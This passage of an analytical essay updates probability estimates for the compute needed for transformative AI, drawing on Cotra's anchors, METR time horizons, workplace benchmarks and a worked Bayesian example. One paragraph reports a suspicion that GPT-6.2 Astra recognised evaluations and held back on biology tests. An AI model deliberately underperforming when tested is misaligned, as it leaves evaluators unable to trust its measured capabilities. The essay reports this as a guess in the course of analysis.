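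When Crox put the faster measured growth trends into Davidson's model, its date for full automation of the economy moved from about 2040 to late 2034. He got to 2030 by also lowering the compute required with 2022 methods from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Alexander reports the 2030 date but attributes it only to the measured trends.

His reason for lowering it is relevant to T because it treats existing systems as a partial success. Davidson's model assumes that 6 OOMs separate AI that can automate 1% of tasks from AI that can automate all of them. Crox guessed that late-2024 systems could automate about 2.5% of AI research, placed them at 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, and calculated the remaining distance. Converting his result to 2020 methods at 3x a year gives a requirement of a little over 10 OOMs. His conservative scenario starts from 1% and assumes a gap of 8 OOMs, which gives about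 13. Full automation is also a stricter standard than TAI. The method is sensible, but modest changes to two guesses move the answer by almost three OOMs.

A published reply to Alexander argued that the 2024 move to reasoning models was a major cause of the speed-up, whereas he had treated it as too small a change to explain the error. The reply noted that GPT-5 was probably less than one OOM larger than GPT-4, while earlier GPT models had each been about two OOMs larger than the one before. A commenter answered that the change had given developers about two years of progress almost free, but that letting a model reason for longer soon costs more than hiring a person. Both could be right, because a one-time gain can explain several good years without changing the long-run trend.

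The reply also objected to Cotra's averaging of several anchors. Alexander had pointed out that the highest and lowest anchors cancel, so that keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. The reply argued that implausible guesses on both sides should make people doubt the method that produced the guess in the middle. David Schneider-Joseph raised a more specific problem, which Alexander highlighted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated how far machine learning fell short of the brain partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they are weak evidence about the methods of 2020 in particular. Her distribution over T therefore has less support than its detail suggests, though this doesn't show whether her estimates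 are too high or too low.

### What the strongest systems can do

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. In May 2026, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks couldn't measure longer horizons reliably.

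The horizon in Cotra's short-horizon anchor describes training, and a model could learn entirely from short pieces of experience and then complete long tasks. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next word can now do a day's programming, which makes the anchor more plausible. Alexander took earlier METR results to rule it out, since models could already do tasks that take people seconds and still weren't transformative. But those results measure the tasks models can complete, not the horizon used in training, and developers have not clearly reached the anchor's median of 8 OOMs, or 9 in Epoch AI's summary.

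Programming tasks are easier to specify and check than ordinary jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they expect of people. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The following month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the successors of both models and four other models fell short of the standard for an employee.

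Freelance work shows a similar gap, though it is closing quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the results. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to that standard when the index came out. Claude Fable 5 later completed 15.8%, about twice the rate of the next best model. The newer models also had better software around them, so some of the improvement may have come from drawing out abilities the models already had.

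Anthropic has described a more dramatic example, reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. An engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days, and the result boots on a laptop and has its own windows, file storage and installer. This resembles Amp on a small scale, and in 2020 few people would have expected it within six years. However, it is Anthropic's own account of a single project, in a field where a program can test most of the work and models can learn from many finished examples.

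AI research that speeds itself up would be the most important evidence for TAI. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released outside the company to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's tests included diagnosing why real research experiments had failed, writing faster code for its chips, and cutting a small language model's training time. thezvi called the improvement on the last test a huge jump, but didn't think the tests alone gave a very good picture.

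These tests measure only parts of a laboratory's work. Its overall progress also depends on choosing good experiments and having the compute to run them, so a large gain on one part could have a small effect on the whole. Earlier in 2026, Alexander judged that self-improvement had barely begun to have an effect, and passing OpenAI's threshold doesn't show that this has changed.

A model may also score below its ability if it recognises a test and holds back. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of noticing when OpenAI was evaluating it. thezvi suspected that it had held back on the biology tests, where OpenAI found little progress but one outside group found large improvements. This was a guess, and the groups may have measured different things. But if a model does hold back, a low score is weaker evidence that it was trained with too little compute.

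### A failure, or a success that isn't visible yet

GPT-4 is the best candidate for a clear failure to produce TAI. It took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts it at about +3.7 if algorithmic progress is 3x a year. Companies have had more than three years to build products around models of that level, and many other developers have matched it. A run of that size, used in anything like the usual way, seems very unlikely to have produced TAI without anyone noticing.

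Around 6 OOMs, the evidence is much weaker. The models that reached this level are recent, and a transformative technology could take longer than a year to change growth statistics. It is also unclear which models count, given the disagreement about algorithms. But the test results suggest that these models would not prove transformative even with more time. A system that can't yet meet the standard for one small research institute's employees probably can't replace workers across most of the economy. Someone might still find a much better way of using the same compute.

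The evidence for Cotra's market argument has changed as well. In 2020, she could point out that no model had had a massive economic impact. By 2026, a single AI company was spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute, which it would be unlikely to do unless customers or investors expected a large return. Hong and colleagues still find that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. So at the level near 6 OOMs, the lack of massive economic impact that Cotra relied on is no longer clear, but growth has not increased by anything like tenfold. We would expect this if the threshold were a few OOMs higher, though it would also fit a threshold that developers passed recently.

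Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has tried to estimate how much a few extra orders of magnitude of effective compute would improve AI systems that already match the best people in a field. For each further order of magnitude, he thinks developers could get three times as many copies, running 1.25 times as fast, with an improvement in ability of about 1.2 standard deviations within the profession. He also describes this improvement in ability as a twentyfold improvement in rank, but prefers standard deviations for abilities beyond the human range.

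Six orders of magnitude would give roughly 700 times as many copies at almost four times the speed, each more than seven standard deviations better. The best person in a profession of two million is only about five standard deviations above the median.

Greenblatt bases this partly on results from within the human range. GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on exams such as the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute. OpenAI's reasoning models also improved by about one standard deviation at a time in competitive programming. Greenblatt puts the gap between a median employee at an AI company and its best few researchers at about three standard deviations. If AI improved at the same rate on whole jobs, crossing that gap would take 2.5 OOMs, or two to three years at recent rates, which makes a threshold between 8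 and 10 OOMs easy to imagine.

But exam results are a weak basis for this. GPT-4 outscored most people on several professional exams but did not replace the professionals. Greenblatt calls his estimate speculative and gives it very wide error bars. It covers how quickly test performance may improve, but not what level of performance would transform the economy.

### Updating the probability of 6 OOMs

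Anna can now use the training runs since 2020 to update her probabilities of 24%, 56% and 20%. If she were certain that developers had made the best use of 6 OOMs and failed, her probabilities would become 0%, 74% and 26%.

She has no grounds for that certainty. Suppose she thinks the absence of visible TAI is half as likely if T is at most 6 as if T is higher. Her 24% then counts for 12 points out of a new total of 88, which gives her 14%, 64% and 23% (the sum is 101% because of rounding). Under the same assumption, the other two invented readers would also lower their probability for the low range, Ben from 15% to 8% and Clara from 30% to 18%.

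This assumes that developers have reached only about 6 OOMs. If the higher estimates of algorithmic progress are right, they have also tested part of the middle range. The table spreads Anna's 56% evenly from 7 to 12 OOMs and halves the probability on each threshold that developers would have passed.

| Efficiency gain per year | Level reached by 2025 | T at most 6 | T from 7 to 12 | T above 12 |
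|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 6.1 | 14% | 64% | 23% |
| 6x | 7.6 | 14% | 62% | 24% |
| 16x | 9.7 | 16% | 57% | 27% |
| 60x | 12.6 | 20% | 47% | 33% |

Faster algorithmic progress is therefore evidence against Kokotajlo's high F(12), even though it brings TAI sooner if a threshold lies just ahead. At the 60x rate, Anna's probability that 12 OOMs is enough drops from 80% to 67%. The low range's probability falls less in the later rows only because more of the other ranges also lose half of theirs.

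Halving the probability of every level up to 6 OOMs leaves too much on the lowest thresholds. At the 3x rate, developers would have passed a threshold of 3 around the end of 2022, so the effects would have had years to appear. They would have passed 6 only in 2025. Anna might put the chance of seeing no TAI by now at 2% if T is 1, and at 5%, 10%, 20%, 35% and 60% if T is 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. If she starts with 4% on each of these levels, their total falls from 24% to between 6% and 7%, with nearly three-quarters of what remains at 5 and 6 OOMs. These likelihoods are invented, but their order is hard to dispute, and they lead to a much larger update than halving does.

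Anna should also take account of what the models can do, not only of the absence of TAI. Systems that finish a day's programming and two-thirds of an office task are more likely if the threshold is a few OOMs away than if it is beyond 12. If she thinks they would be half as likely with a threshold beyond 12, her 20% above 12 OOMs counts for only 10 points. With the graded likelihoods included, she now puts about 7% on T at most 6, 79% on 7 to 12 and 14% above 12. Her F(6) has fallen by more than two-thirds since she read about the five designs, while her F(12) has risen from 80% to 86%.
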